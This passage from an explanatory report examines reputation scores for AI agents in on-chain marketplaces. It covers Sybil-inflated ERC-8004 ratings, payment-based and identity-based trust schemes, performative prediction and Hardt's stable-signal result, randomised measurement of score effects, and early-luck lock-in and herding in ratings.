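| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

Removing the flagged ratings left about 5,500 of the 34,461 rated agents with at least one rating. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base no longer had a score.

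The method can flag innocent people, because thousands of strangers may get their first coins from the same cryptocurrency exchange. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges. The method can also miss real coordination, because an operator can fund its accounts from several places or through a smart contract. The study describes 80 accounts on Base that one operator funded through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The method would not flag this group for its shared funding, because the direct funder was a contract.

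How much this matters depends on the network. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there. Nearly three quarters of the ratings from these 20 raters were exactly 70. Even if one doubts the method, it is hard to see these as the independent opinions of 20 clients. The figure for Base depends more on the funding trail, so it could be far off if many raters used the same exchange.

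Coordinated ratings can be honest. A company that tests agents automatically from several accounts would produce much the same pattern. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the agent's score by a median of 7.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 10.3 on BNB Smart Chain and 9.0 on Base. Some of the lower ratings may be sabotage, but on BNB Smart Chain a stock score of 70 would pull down any agent that other raters had scored higher. The mixed scales make all three shifts hard to interpret.

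### What the standard's authors expected

According to the standard's later draft, Sybil attacks remain possible, and the protocol's contribution is to make ratings public in a common format. For defence, the protocol relies on readers to choose which raters and tags to count, and on outside services to do the more sophisticated scoring, including scoring the raters themselves.

Xiong and colleagues answer that no services for scoring raters exist yet, that tags have no agreed meaning, and that outside services still have to work from the same unreliable ratings. They sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper in response to the team's feedback, which they do not quote.

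The first defence is stronger than this exchange suggests, at least for some buyers. If a buyer trusts five security firms and counts only their ratings, neither a rating of 3,090 nor a thousand fake accounts will affect the result. But the five firms probably haven't rated the agent in question. Personal scores such as TRAVOS have the same weakness when the person asking has no useful contacts.

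A few outside services, including Quicknode's filter, have started to fill the gap. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets a format for ratings and makes raters who follow it eligible for a trusted list. Xiong and colleagues mention Helixa, which computes its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base instead of using the plain mean. Each service protects only the buyers who use it, and an agent may score well with one and badly with another.

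Singh recommends counting only ratings that come from known clients or include proof of payment. Relying on known clients is safer. On Base, the study flagged about 93% of ratings that claimed a payment, roughly the same share as for ratings that did not. Anyone can enter a receipt number, so the proof is useful only if the reader checks that the money went from that rater to that agent.

Xiong and colleagues propose changing the standard to include a fixed unit and range for each tag, a median or trimmed mean instead of the plain mean, a limit on each rater's influence, and a verified interaction behind every rating. A median would keep a single enormous value from distorting an agent's score. It would do less for agents with little feedback, because three fake ratings are enough to determine the median when there are only two honest ones. On Ethereum, rated agents had only two ratings on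 average.

### The record in late 2026

The registries are much larger than they were in May. At the end of November 2026, Aspern, a service that analyses public data on agents, counted 2,358,039 registrations and 911,582 ratings. Part of the increase is because Aspern counted more networks than the study did.

Ten addresses wrote 34% of those ratings, an average of about 31,000 each. They may belong to automated testers that check thousands of agents, so the number alone doesn't show fraud. But whoever controls those addresses has a large influence on any score that counts all raters. Of the 236,802 agents with a rating, 217,859 (92%) had exactly one rater. For those agents, no formula can compare raters, and a buyer has to decide whether to believe that one rater.

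On 30 November, Aspern also contacted 2,088 of the agents' servers to test whether they were running, and 279 (13%) returned a successful response. A server can host many agents, so the share of working agents may differ, but the result supports the suspicion that many listed services do not respond.

The ratings also provide little evidence of how agents judge one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David's study of Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, found that about 95% of agents had no rater and that agents rarely rated one another. Commenters on the analysis pointed out that agents may interact without leaving a record on a blockchain. Ethereum also has higher fees than other networks, which may discourage ratings there.

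### Payments as a source of evidence

Payments far outnumber ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 66,073,201 x402 payments made across 16 networks from 23 March to 26 August 2026, more than seventy for every rating that Aspern found in the registries' whole history.

The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent and a mean of about nine cents. They went to 50,390 providers, an average of about $121 each. They came from 162,882 buyers, but these are blockchain accounts, and many may belong to people or simple scripts. In Aspern's separate data, only 916 of the 97,593 accounts that had ever paid belonged to an agent Aspern could name.

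Ramji and colleagues note that services in which a third party evaluates each job can charge a minimum of around $1, a hundred times the median payment. They find that existing marketplaces instead rely on vetted lists, such as x402 Bazaar, or rank providers by number of payments, number of buyers or total volume. These rankings are based on behaviour, but they measure only popularity, and a provider can inflate them by paying itself from other accounts.

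Anduin is an alternative rating that each buyer derives from payments by other buyers who use the same providers. In a test on past data, its top recommendation was the next new provider the buyer paid for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of buyers. Payment records therefore help predict whom a buyer will pay, but they don't establish that the provider did good work, since buyers can pay for a bad service too.

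### Systems that verify identity

Systems that handle larger purchases start with the agent's identity and authorisation, because a merchant who receives a large order wants to establish both. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk for Nordic merchants, cites Meta's statement that purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200. A $200 purchase equals 20,000 median x402 payments.

The card networks' schemes address both. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and its directory of agents help merchants tell verified agents from other automated traffic. Mastercard lets only registered agents pay through Agent Pay and is working on a way to trace each action to the customer's permission. Birch describes no score for past behaviour in either scheme. Registration mainly protects the seller, who needs to know that the payment is genuine.

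Agent Name Service, an open standard that is now a Linux Foundation project, works in a similar way for agents on the wider internet. Sine (2026) explains in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that it lets a business check who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether the operator or software has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard, so his account is not independent. In one of his examples, a supplier buys a purchasing agent, keeps its name, and adjusts it to recommend the supplier's own products.

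ERC-8004 has the same problem when an operator sells β's token along with its good ratings. An identity check could warn customers that β has a new owner or model, so they could discount the older ratings.

Some scores for agents do not measure past work. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal would have checkers inspect an agent's code, web address and wallet, and give risk scores from 0 to 100. The wallet check covers transaction history and lists of known threats, but none of the checks measure whether clients got what they paid for. A new agent with clean code could score well on its first day, so the score is useful when an agent has no record. But buyers could easily mistake it for a record of good work, because scores that do measure past work use the same 0 to 100 scale.

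## What happens when a score changes the outcomes it measures?

An agent's score determines what work the agent gets, and that work may change its success rate. The formulas that turn an agent's record into a score don't account for this, because they assume the agent has a success rate that the score only has to estimate. Similarly, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the outcome it predicts because people or systems act on it. The theory is general, but applying it to AI agents takes some inference because few studies have measured any part of the feedback loop with agents in it.

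### Stable and optimal predictors

A predictor is a rule that turns what a marketplace knows about an agent into a score. Write θ for its settings. Ordinary statistics assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whatever the predictor. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of agents' features and outcomes that appears once predictor θ is in use. A loss function measures how far off a prediction was, for example by the squared difference between score and outcome. The performative risk of a predictor is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

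PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

A predictor is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each predictor on the data its own use would produce.

The two can differ, and the paper's example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose half the agents on a market are strong (*x* = +1) and half are weak (*x* = −1). The predictor gives each agent a score of 0.5 + θ*x*, and the agent then succeeds with probability

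0.5 + μ*x* + εθ*x*

Here μ is the real difference between agents and ε is the effect of the score. If both are 0.2 and θ = 0, every agent has a score of 0.5, and strong agents succeed 70% of the time. An ordinary fit to those data gives θ = μ = 0.20, so strong agents get a score of 0.70. Once buyers act on that score, strong agents succeed 74% of the time. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimum is higher, at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33.

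| Predictor | Score of strong agents | Their success rate | Success rate of weak agents | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no information, θ = 0 | 0.50 | 70% | 30% | 0.250 |
| ordinary fit, θ = 0.20 | 0.70 | 74% | 26% | 0.194 |
| stable point, θ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 0.188 |
| optimum, θ = 0.33 | 0.83 | 77% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal predictor's scores are too extreme. It gives strong agents 0.83 when they succeed 77% of the time, and it scores weak agents too low by the same amount. It still has the lowest loss, because extreme scores push success rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning, in their survey *Performative Prediction*. On data collected at the stable point, the optimal predictor (θ = 0.33) has a loss of 0.194, against 0.188 for the stable predictor, and it does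 better only after its scores have changed the data.

This optimum is odd for a marketplace because a lower performative risk means the scores fit the outcomes better, but clients as a group may not benefit. The overall success rate is 50% in every row of the table, so the better-fitting predictors only move successes from weak agents to strong ones.

A marketplace can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the predictor changes. Optimality is much harder to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the marketplace would have to compare the predictor with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since retraining on the data at a stable point returns the same predictor even if a better one exists.

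### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable point if three quantities are in the right proportion. The first is the sensitivity ε: when the predictor's settings change by one unit, the data distribution shifts by at most ε. (They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) The second is β, a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. The third is γ, the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. Retraining converges if

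ε < γ/β

and after *k* rounds the remaining distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the initial distance. In words, the data must respond to the predictor weakly compared with how firmly they pin down the best fit. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the initial error. Under slightly different conditions, the paper also proves that stable and optimal predictors lie close together when ε is small.

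Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and always 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and the best available prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. A market might behave much like this if buyers supervised only the agents scoring below 0.5 and agents did good work only under supervision.

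The problem there comes from the jump at 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1950s argument by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon that if the outcome responds continuously to a public prediction, at least one prediction comes true. In a square with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must cross the diagonal, where the two are equal. A cut-off breaks the line, so it can miss the diagonal. A cut-off can also leave two different scores that would each come true if published, which matters most when scores control access to credit.

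The theory also assumes that past scores have no lasting effect on the market. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the basic version the environment responds to each predictor as if it were the first one deployed. This assumption is doubtful for agents. If an agent lost six months of work because of a low score and its operator moved the computing budget elsewhere, correcting the score would not immediately restore the old success rate. Some later versions of the theory allow for lasting effects.

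### How a score could change an agent's work

An agent's score could be partly self-fulfilling. A high score could raise the agent's success rate because buyers may send it easier or better-specified jobs, capable agents may prefer it as a partner, and its operator may spend the extra income on more computing power or a better model. A low score would have the opposite effect.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a job market that includes part of this loop. Agents bid for jobs, each result updates a Beta score that gives older results less weight, and the score affects who wins the next job. Under the standard hiring rule, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 can charge about 54% more than one with 0.6 and be equally attractive, apart from random noise. Agents can also improve by doing jobs, so those with good scores get more practice.

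When agents that acted at random could take many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share. With only one type of job, the Gini coefficient (0 if all agents get the same, close to 1 if one gets everything) was 0.70. With 64 types of job and a separate reputation for each, it was 0.24, because agents could specialise. Reputation mattered less when Chiu and colleagues had language models do the bidding. In one experiment, an agent following a fixed rule of pursuing the best-paid jobs ended with the highest average reputation, 3.36 stars out of five, but the smallest market share, 3.2%.

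This is decent evidence that scores can concentrate work in a market built like this one, but weaker evidence about whether they change the quality of the work. In the simulation's main experiments, a job's result depends on the agent's skill, and a score can affect skill only through opportunities to practise or train. The simulated agents never got easier jobs or more computing power because of a good reputation.

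There is also some evidence that AI agents respond to scores when they are the buyers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a 2025 study of AI shopping agents, all three models favoured cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews. A product's position in the list could also drastically change its chance of being selected. When the experimenters attached badges to products at random, the agents favoured products with a platform endorsement and penalised those marked as advertisements. Unlike these products, an agent for hire might improve as it gets more business, but the experiment could not test that.

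A high score could also be self-defeating. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system whose prediction of the fastest route draws so many drivers that the route becomes slow. An agent that everyone hires may similarly have to spread a fixed amount of computing power over more jobs. Buyers may stop checking the work of an agent with a score of 0.95, which gives its operator less reason to pay for careful work. This is worse than congestion because unchecked failures may be recorded as successes. Quality would then fall while the measured success rate stayed the same or rose.

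Some predictions are meant to be self-defeating. Schools predict which students will drop out so that they can help those students stay. A marketplace could similarly help a low-scoring agent succeed by adding a human reviewer to its jobs. Operators can respond to a score too, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes responses that only game the scoring rule from those that bring real improvement.

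The strength of these effects depends on how many buyers use the same score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the average change a platform can cause in its participants' data by changing its algorithm. In one simple model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two competing platforms with interchangeable services have none. By the same reasoning, an agent with a bad score on one marketplace can move to another, unless the other marketplace copies the score.

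### Hardt's stable signal

The older theorem applies mainly when predictions have a weak effect. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July, asks what happens when the effect is strong. For a single agent, the basic model is

next score = *s* + *b* × current score

The stable signal *s* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the score, such as the part due to the agent's real quality. The feedback strength *b* is how much of a displayed score carries over into the next measured outcome. In each round, the marketplace measures the agent's average outcome under its current score and uses that average as the new score. If *b* is between −1 and 1, the score settles at *s*/(1 − *b*), wherever it started.

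Two equally good agents might have scores of 0.2 and 0.8 only because of luck. If each round multiplies the gap between them by *b*, the gap after five rounds is 0.05 when *b* = 0.6, but 0.46 when *b* = 0.95. In the second case, the gap takes 49 rounds to shrink to 0.05. That might be acceptable for a web service that the marketplace re-scores daily, but for auditors that it re-scores every quarter, it would take about twelve years.

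In Hardt's example, a click is 90% due to the platform's ranking and 10% due to the item's quality. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality, because the platform's influence only passes on what was in the previous score, while quality adds the same amount every round. At *b* = 0.9, the initial error halves about every seven rounds.

At least when *b* is the same for all agents, the final scores rank them in the right order but exaggerate the differences in *s*. The formula divides *s* by 1 − *b*, which at *b* = 0.95 means multiplying by 20, so two agents with *s* = 0.040 and *s* = 0.045 would settle at 0.80 and 0.90. These scores would be accurate, since the agents would succeed 80% and 90% of the time, but nearly all of the difference a buyer saw would come from how the market treated them.

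A self-defeating score has a negative *b* and understates the differences between agents. With *b* = −0.5, agents with *s* = 0.90 and *s* = 0.75 settle at scores of 0.60 and 0.50. The scores also overshoot before they settle. If the first agent started at 0.20, its next scores would be 0.80, 0.50 and 0.65.

### Damping the loop

If *b* is 1 or more, the basic model has no stable point that retraining can reach from an arbitrary start. With *b* = 1.2, every round widens an accidental gap by 20%, until the scores hit the ends of the scale. Hardt shows that regularisation can prevent this. Regularisation adds a penalty for large predictions, here δ times the square of the score, when the marketplace fits the new scores. The update becomes

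next score = (*s* + *b* × current score)/(1 + δ)

and it converges whenever the size of *b* is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the multiplier for *b* = 1.2 drops to 0.6. A penalty also speeds up slow cases. With *b* = 0.95 and δ = 0.5, the gap of 0.6 shrinks to 0.06 after five rounds instead of 0.46.

Taken literally, this penalty pulls every score towards zero, which would be a bad idea in a market where low scores lead to worse work. A marketplace could instead pull scores towards the market average, and the multiplier would be the same. The two agents that would have settled at 0.80 and 0.90 would then settle at about 0.845 and 0.855. Their order is still right, but the gap is about a tenth of what it was, so it is harder to detect from a finite number of jobs. If the marketplace knows *b*, it can restore the original gap by multiplying each agent's distance from the average by (1 + δ − *b*)/(1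 − *b*), which is 11 here.

Cairn's shrinkage looks similar, but its pull fades as evidence accumulates, so it does little about feedback on an agent with thousands of jobs.

A ranked list depends only on the order of the scores, so a marketplace can rescale the whole set to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that retraining then converges to the right proportions between the agents' scores for any positive *b*, unless it starts from exactly the opposite pattern. Convergence gets slower as *b* grows.

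### Reading *b* from two updates

Hardt also shows that two successive updates are enough to recover *b*, without waiting for the scores to settle. If there is no penalty, *b* is the second change in the score divided by the first. Suppose an agent's score goes from 0.30 to 0.50 and then to 0.60. The changes are 0.20 and 0.10, so *b* = 0.5. Then *s* = 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35, and the score will settle at 0.35/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. With a penalty, *b* is the ratio of the changes multiplied by 1 + δ.

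This result is about averages over unlimited data. If each new score came from 100 jobs, the estimate of *b* in this example would have a standard error of about 0.35, making it nearly useless for a single agent. Pooling 100 agents with the same *b* and similar changes would reduce the standard error to about 0.035.

The calculation also requires *s* and *b* to stay fixed, as Hardt points out. Suppose the operator upgrades the agent's model between the two updates and *s* rises from 0.35 to 0.40. The last score is then 0.65 instead of 0.60, and the calculation gives *b* = 0.75 because it counts the agent's improvement as feedback from the score.

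Many reputation scores are running averages, which causes a similar error because they move only part of the way towards the latest results. If a score moves a tenth of the way each round and the true *b* is 0.5, each change in the displayed score is 0.95 times the one before. A marketplace that applied the method to its displayed scores would conclude that its market was almost entirely self-fulfilling. It needs to use the raw outcomes from each round.

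### Where the stable-signal result could fail

*s* is whatever part of the outcome stays the same when the score changes, whether or not it reflects quality. If an operator's fake accounts praise its agent at a steady rate, that praise is part of *s*, and retraining will preserve it. Feedback also magnifies it. Fake praise that adds 0.05 to *s* adds 0.10 to the settled score when *b* = 0.5, and 0.25 when *b* = 0.8. A steady bias among honest raters would have the same effect.

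The ranking can also be wrong if *b* differs between agents. Hardt's model allows this, and each agent then settles at its own *s*/(1 − *b*). An agent with *s* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.5 settles at 0.60. One with *s* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.2 settles at 0.44, although its own contribution is larger. Such differences seem likely, because a well-funded operator can use a good reputation to get more computing power and a hobbyist may not be able to.

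Whether this reversal matters depends on what the buyer wants to know. The scores of 0.60 and 0.44 correctly forecast how the two agents will do if the market keeps treating them as it does now. But a buyer who offered both the same job on the same terms, without the advantages of reputation, would do better with the second agent.

The most important assumption for agent markets is that every agent keeps being observed. In Hardt's model, the predictor may change how often each kind of agent appears in the data by any amount, as long as none disappears. This works because the best fit for one kind of agent doesn't depend on how many of the others there are. But if buyers refuse everyone below 0.5, an agent that starts at 0.2 gets no jobs, so it produces no outcomes and its score stays at 0.2 however good it is. The strict filter in the Cairn simulations failed for the same reason. An agent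 that gets one job a year technically satisfies the assumption, but its score would take decades to recover.

Hardt's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that strong feedback must ruin a scoring system. It offers much less reassurance about a particular marketplace, because the operator would have to know the marketplace's *b* and low-scoring agents would have to keep getting hired.

### Measuring the effect of a score

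Comparing scores with outcomes shows whether the scores are calibrated, for example whether agents with a score of 0.8 succeed 80% of the time, but it shows little about feedback. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster allowed to choose predictions partly at random can always find calibrated ones, however the predictions affect the outcomes. It also proves that such predictions can have the worst possible performative risk and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

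Suppose a market has only trivial jobs and impossible ones, and an agent's score sets the share of trivial jobs it gets. An agent with a score of 0.5 succeeds half the time, and one with a score of 0.9 succeeds 90% of the time. Every score comes true, even one that the marketplace chose at random. If the marketplace gave every agent 0.5, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not help predict the outcome of any job.

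Past records may not show how a score affects outcomes either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why. If a fixed formula computes the score from an agent's record, two agents with the same record always have the same score. Nobody sees how an agent with that record would have done under a different score, so the effect of the score cannot be separated from the effect of the record without further assumptions.

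A score's effect on outcomes can sometimes be separated from the effect of the agent's quality, such as when scores contain some randomness or are rounded. If a marketplace rounds to half stars, an agent at 4.24 shows 4.0 stars and one at 4.26 shows 4.5. The two are practically equal in quality, so a clear difference in their later results probably comes from the stars. That comparison fails if operators can push their agents over the threshold, for example by buying one more good rating.

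The marketplace must store each outcome with the score the buyer saw. This is hard under ERC-8004 because readers compute their own scores, and the public record does not contain the one a buyer acted on.

Random display is the most direct method, and an experiment on web search shows that it is practical. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random for more than 80 people over five months, covering about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. Because the order was random, differences in the quality of the results can't explain the drop. The experiment measured people's clicks, which are more like an agent being hired than an agent doing a job well.

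A marketplace for agents could estimate *b* by randomising the scores it shows. Suppose it takes agents that have earned a score of 0.80 and shows 0.85 to some buyers and 0.75 to others. If the agents succeed in 82% of jobs for the first group and 78% for the second, a 0.10 difference in score has produced a 0.04 difference in success rate, so *b* is about 0.4. To get a standard error of 0.1 on that estimate, the marketplace would need about 3,200 jobs in each group. A platform with many small jobs could reach that number by pooling its agents, but one that arranges a few audits a month could not. Showing buyers a wrong score is also mildly deceptive. Hiding the score from a random share of buyers would avoid the deception, but it would test the effect of seeing a score at all, not of seeing a higher or lower one.

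The marketplace could also assign a small share of jobs at random, regardless of score. This would show how low-scoring agents do when they get ordinary work, and it would keep every agent in the data, as the stable-signal result requires. However, some clients would get a worse agent than they could have had. The marketplace should not randomly assign a job like the audit of a $10 million contract, so it would have to use cheap jobs with results that are easy to check. An agent's record on those jobs may be a poor guide to how well it would do on audits.

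Randomising at different stages can show how a score affects outcomes. If the marketplace assigns the job first and then decides at random whether the buyer sees the score, any difference must come from what happens after hiring, such as the buyer checking the work less. The experiment would also need an independent check of the work, because high-scoring agents would seem better if buyers stopped looking for faults.

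Randomised experiments can still mislead when one agent's treatment affects another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) analyses experiments that show predictions to judges in some cases and withhold them in others. If seeing predictions in some cases changes how a judge decides the rest, or if capacity is limited, comparing the two groups of cases can badly overestimate or underestimate the effect. A similar problem arises when agents compete for a limited number of jobs. If agents α and β would normally get 50 jobs each, and raising α's displayed score moves ten jobs from β to α, the experiment shows a gap of 20 jobs even though α gained only ten. Raising both scores together might not have changed either agent's total.

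The marketplace can reduce this problem by randomising whole groups that rarely compete with each other, such as job categories, and changing the scores of all the agents in a group together. This leaves far fewer independent comparisons, because a marketplace with 20 categories has only 20 units to compare, however many thousands of jobs they contain.

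## Can early luck decide which agents stay on top?

Early luck can decide which agents stay on top if buyers always hire the agent with the highest score, because an agent that gets no work gets no new ratings. Suppose agent A completes 80% of its jobs and agent B completes 60%. Each agent's Beta score is (successes + 1)/(jobs + 2), so both start at 0.5. The top scorer gets every job, and a tie goes to whichever agent did the last one.

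A gets the first job and fails, which happens one time in five. Its score drops to 1/3, and B, still at 0.5, gets the next job. Buyers will return to A only if B's score falls below 1/3, which takes 2*s* + 2 failures if B has *s* successes. Equivalently, a tally that starts at zero, rises by 2 with each of B's successes and drops by 1 with each of its failures must reach −2 before A gets another job.

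Let *x* be the chance that the tally ever drops one point below its current level. B's next job fails with probability 0.4, and the tally drops at once. With probability 0.6 the job succeeds, and the tally then has to drop three points, which has a chance of *x*³. So

*x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*³

and the solution that applies is about 0.457. (Another solution is 1, but the tally rises by 0.8 per job on average, so a drop isn't certain.) Dropping two points has a chance of *x*², or 0.21, which leaves a 0.79 chance that A never works again.

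If B gets the first job instead, A may never work. B stays on top as long as its failures never outnumber its successes, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one in three. A is then stuck in a cold start, where a newcomer gets no work because it has no record and can't build a record without work. If a coin toss decides who goes first, about a quarter of such markets shut out the better agent in one of these two ways. Clients in those markets see 40 failures per hundred jobs instead of 20.

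This is lock-in, a state in which early ratings fix the ranking and better agents cannot overtake worse ones. It can happen even when every rating is honest. B's score settles at 0.60, which is correct. Only A's score is wrong, and it stays wrong because nobody tests A again. Hardt's result that retraining recovers the right order does not apply here, because it depends on every agent continuing to work.

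The example assumes that buyers always follow the score. In practice, how bad lock-in gets depends on how closely buyers follow scores, and on whether a displayed score also influences the people or systems that rate the agent next.

### Experiments on people

Sales records can't show whether early luck decides which agents stay on top. Healy (2014) explains in *Success breeds success up to a point* that a runaway success may be due to luck, a bandwagon, or quality that only becomes visible gradually. Experimenters can separate these causes by running the same market several times or by assigning early success at random.

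For their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split into eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. A song's market share in the group without download counts served as the measure of its quality.

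In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group that chose independently. The worlds also differed in which songs succeeded, even though they had the same songs and listeners were assigned to them at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid, inequality and unpredictability rose.

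A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the true ranking. The false popularity became real over time for most songs but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. An agent as far ahead of its rivals as those songs were might also recover from a bad start, as long as buyers still saw it on the list.

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors handed out early success at random on the funding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. Recipients later did better than people who had received nothing. However, Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success* reports that larger gifts led to no more later success than small ones. This matters for lock-in because rivals can still catch up with a leader whose advantage stops growing.

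The petitions were the weakest case. The original test, with 200 petitions, found that free signatures had no significant effect on how fast others signed. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 nearly identical petitions and varied the number of free signatures more widely. More free signatures did bring more real ones, but the effect was small.

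Amanda Pallais's 2014 experiment on an online labour market is closest to the situation of a new agent. Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers for data entry and posted either detailed or brief public evaluations of them. These workers then found substantially more work than comparable applicants Pallais had not hired, and detailed evaluations helped more than brief ones. Pallais argues that the first employer pays to learn whether a newcomer is good, while other employers can use that information for free. Employers therefore try too few newcomers, even when each employer acts sensibly.

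A displayed score can affect later ratings as well as who gets chosen. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in 2013 on a news site similar to Reddit, with 101,281 comments over five months. They randomly gave each new comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote, according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that seeing earlier ratings makes later ones path-dependent, meaning they depend on the order in which opinions arrived.

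The downvotes had no lasting effect, because readers of the news site could see a comment whatever its score, and others offset the downvotes with upvotes. The duped agent in the opening example gets no such help, because nobody hires it and so nobody discovers that its score is unfair.

Upvotes also set off a bandwagon for topics such as politics and business, but not for economics or IT, possibly because opinions on politics are more subjective. If so, a displayed score should have little influence on the rating of a bug fix, because a test suite can supply that rating, and more influence on the rating of an audit report that the client can't check. Lock-in through hiring can happen with either kind of work, because it doesn't require displayed scores to influence ratings.

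### When raters follow the displayed score

Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, work out where a score ends up if each rater sees the current average before rating. In their model,

rating = λ × displayed average + (1 − λ) × rater's own opinion

where λ runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (a pure follower) and can differ from rater to rater. The right answer is μ, the average of everyone's own opinion.

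**The score corrects itself** if λ is unrelated to opinion, so that satisfied clients are no more swayed than dissatisfied ones. The effect of early luck then fades and the average approaches μ, but this can take a very long time. If every rater has the same λ, the remaining early error is inversely proportional to the number of ratings raised to the power 1 − λ. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as many ratings when λ = 0, 100 times as many when λ = 0.5, and 100,000 times as many when λ = 0.8. Few agents will keep the same model long enough to collect that many ratings.

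Giving recent ratings more weight helps. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, prove that scores still converge to the right answer under a wide class of such weightings, and that any finite number of fake ratings eventually stops affecting the score. If each rating's weight is proportional to its position, so that the tenth counts ten times as much as the first, the case of λ = 0.5 needs 10 times as many ratings instead of 100 times as many. On real ratings, they found that a suitable weighting sped up convergence by 41% for Amazon and 62% for TripAdvisor. A constant forgetting factor like Jøsang and Ismail's is outside this class because it keeps the score fluctuating indefinitely.

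**The score settles on a wrong value** if λ and opinion go together. The end point is then

μ − (covariance of λ and opinion)/(1 − average λ)

which is the same as averaging the opinions with each rater's independence, 1 − λ, as the weight. For instance, half of an agent's clients might think it deserves 0.9 and be hard to sway (λ = 0.2), while the other half think it deserves 0.5 but suspect that their own instructions were to blame (λ = 0.8). The true average is 0.70, and the score settles at 0.82. It would outrank an agent with a true average of 0.75 whose clients were all equally easy to sway. More ratings won't fix this.

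The score can settle at more than one value if λ also depends on the displayed average. Kontalexi and colleagues prove that this can't happen when raters trust the average less the further it is from their own experience. It can happen when they trust it more. Suppose half of an agent's jobs are perfect (1) and half are useless (0). Clients mostly trust their own experience (λ = 0.1) when the average is within 0.5 of it, but assume their case was unusual (λ = 0.9) when the average is further away. If the early average *x* is above 0.5, satisfied clients give 0.9 + 0.1*x* and dissatisfied ones give 0.9*x*. New ratings then average (*x* + 0.9)/2, so the score moves to 0.9. If the early average is below 0.5, the score moves to 0.1 instead. The first few clients therefore decide which of these scores the agent ends up with, although its true average is 0.5.

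When Kontalexi and colleagues shuffled the order of the same 10,000 raters in a simulation, the results ended at one of two widely separated points, depending on the order. This required strongly polarised opinions, which work that either passes or fails produces.

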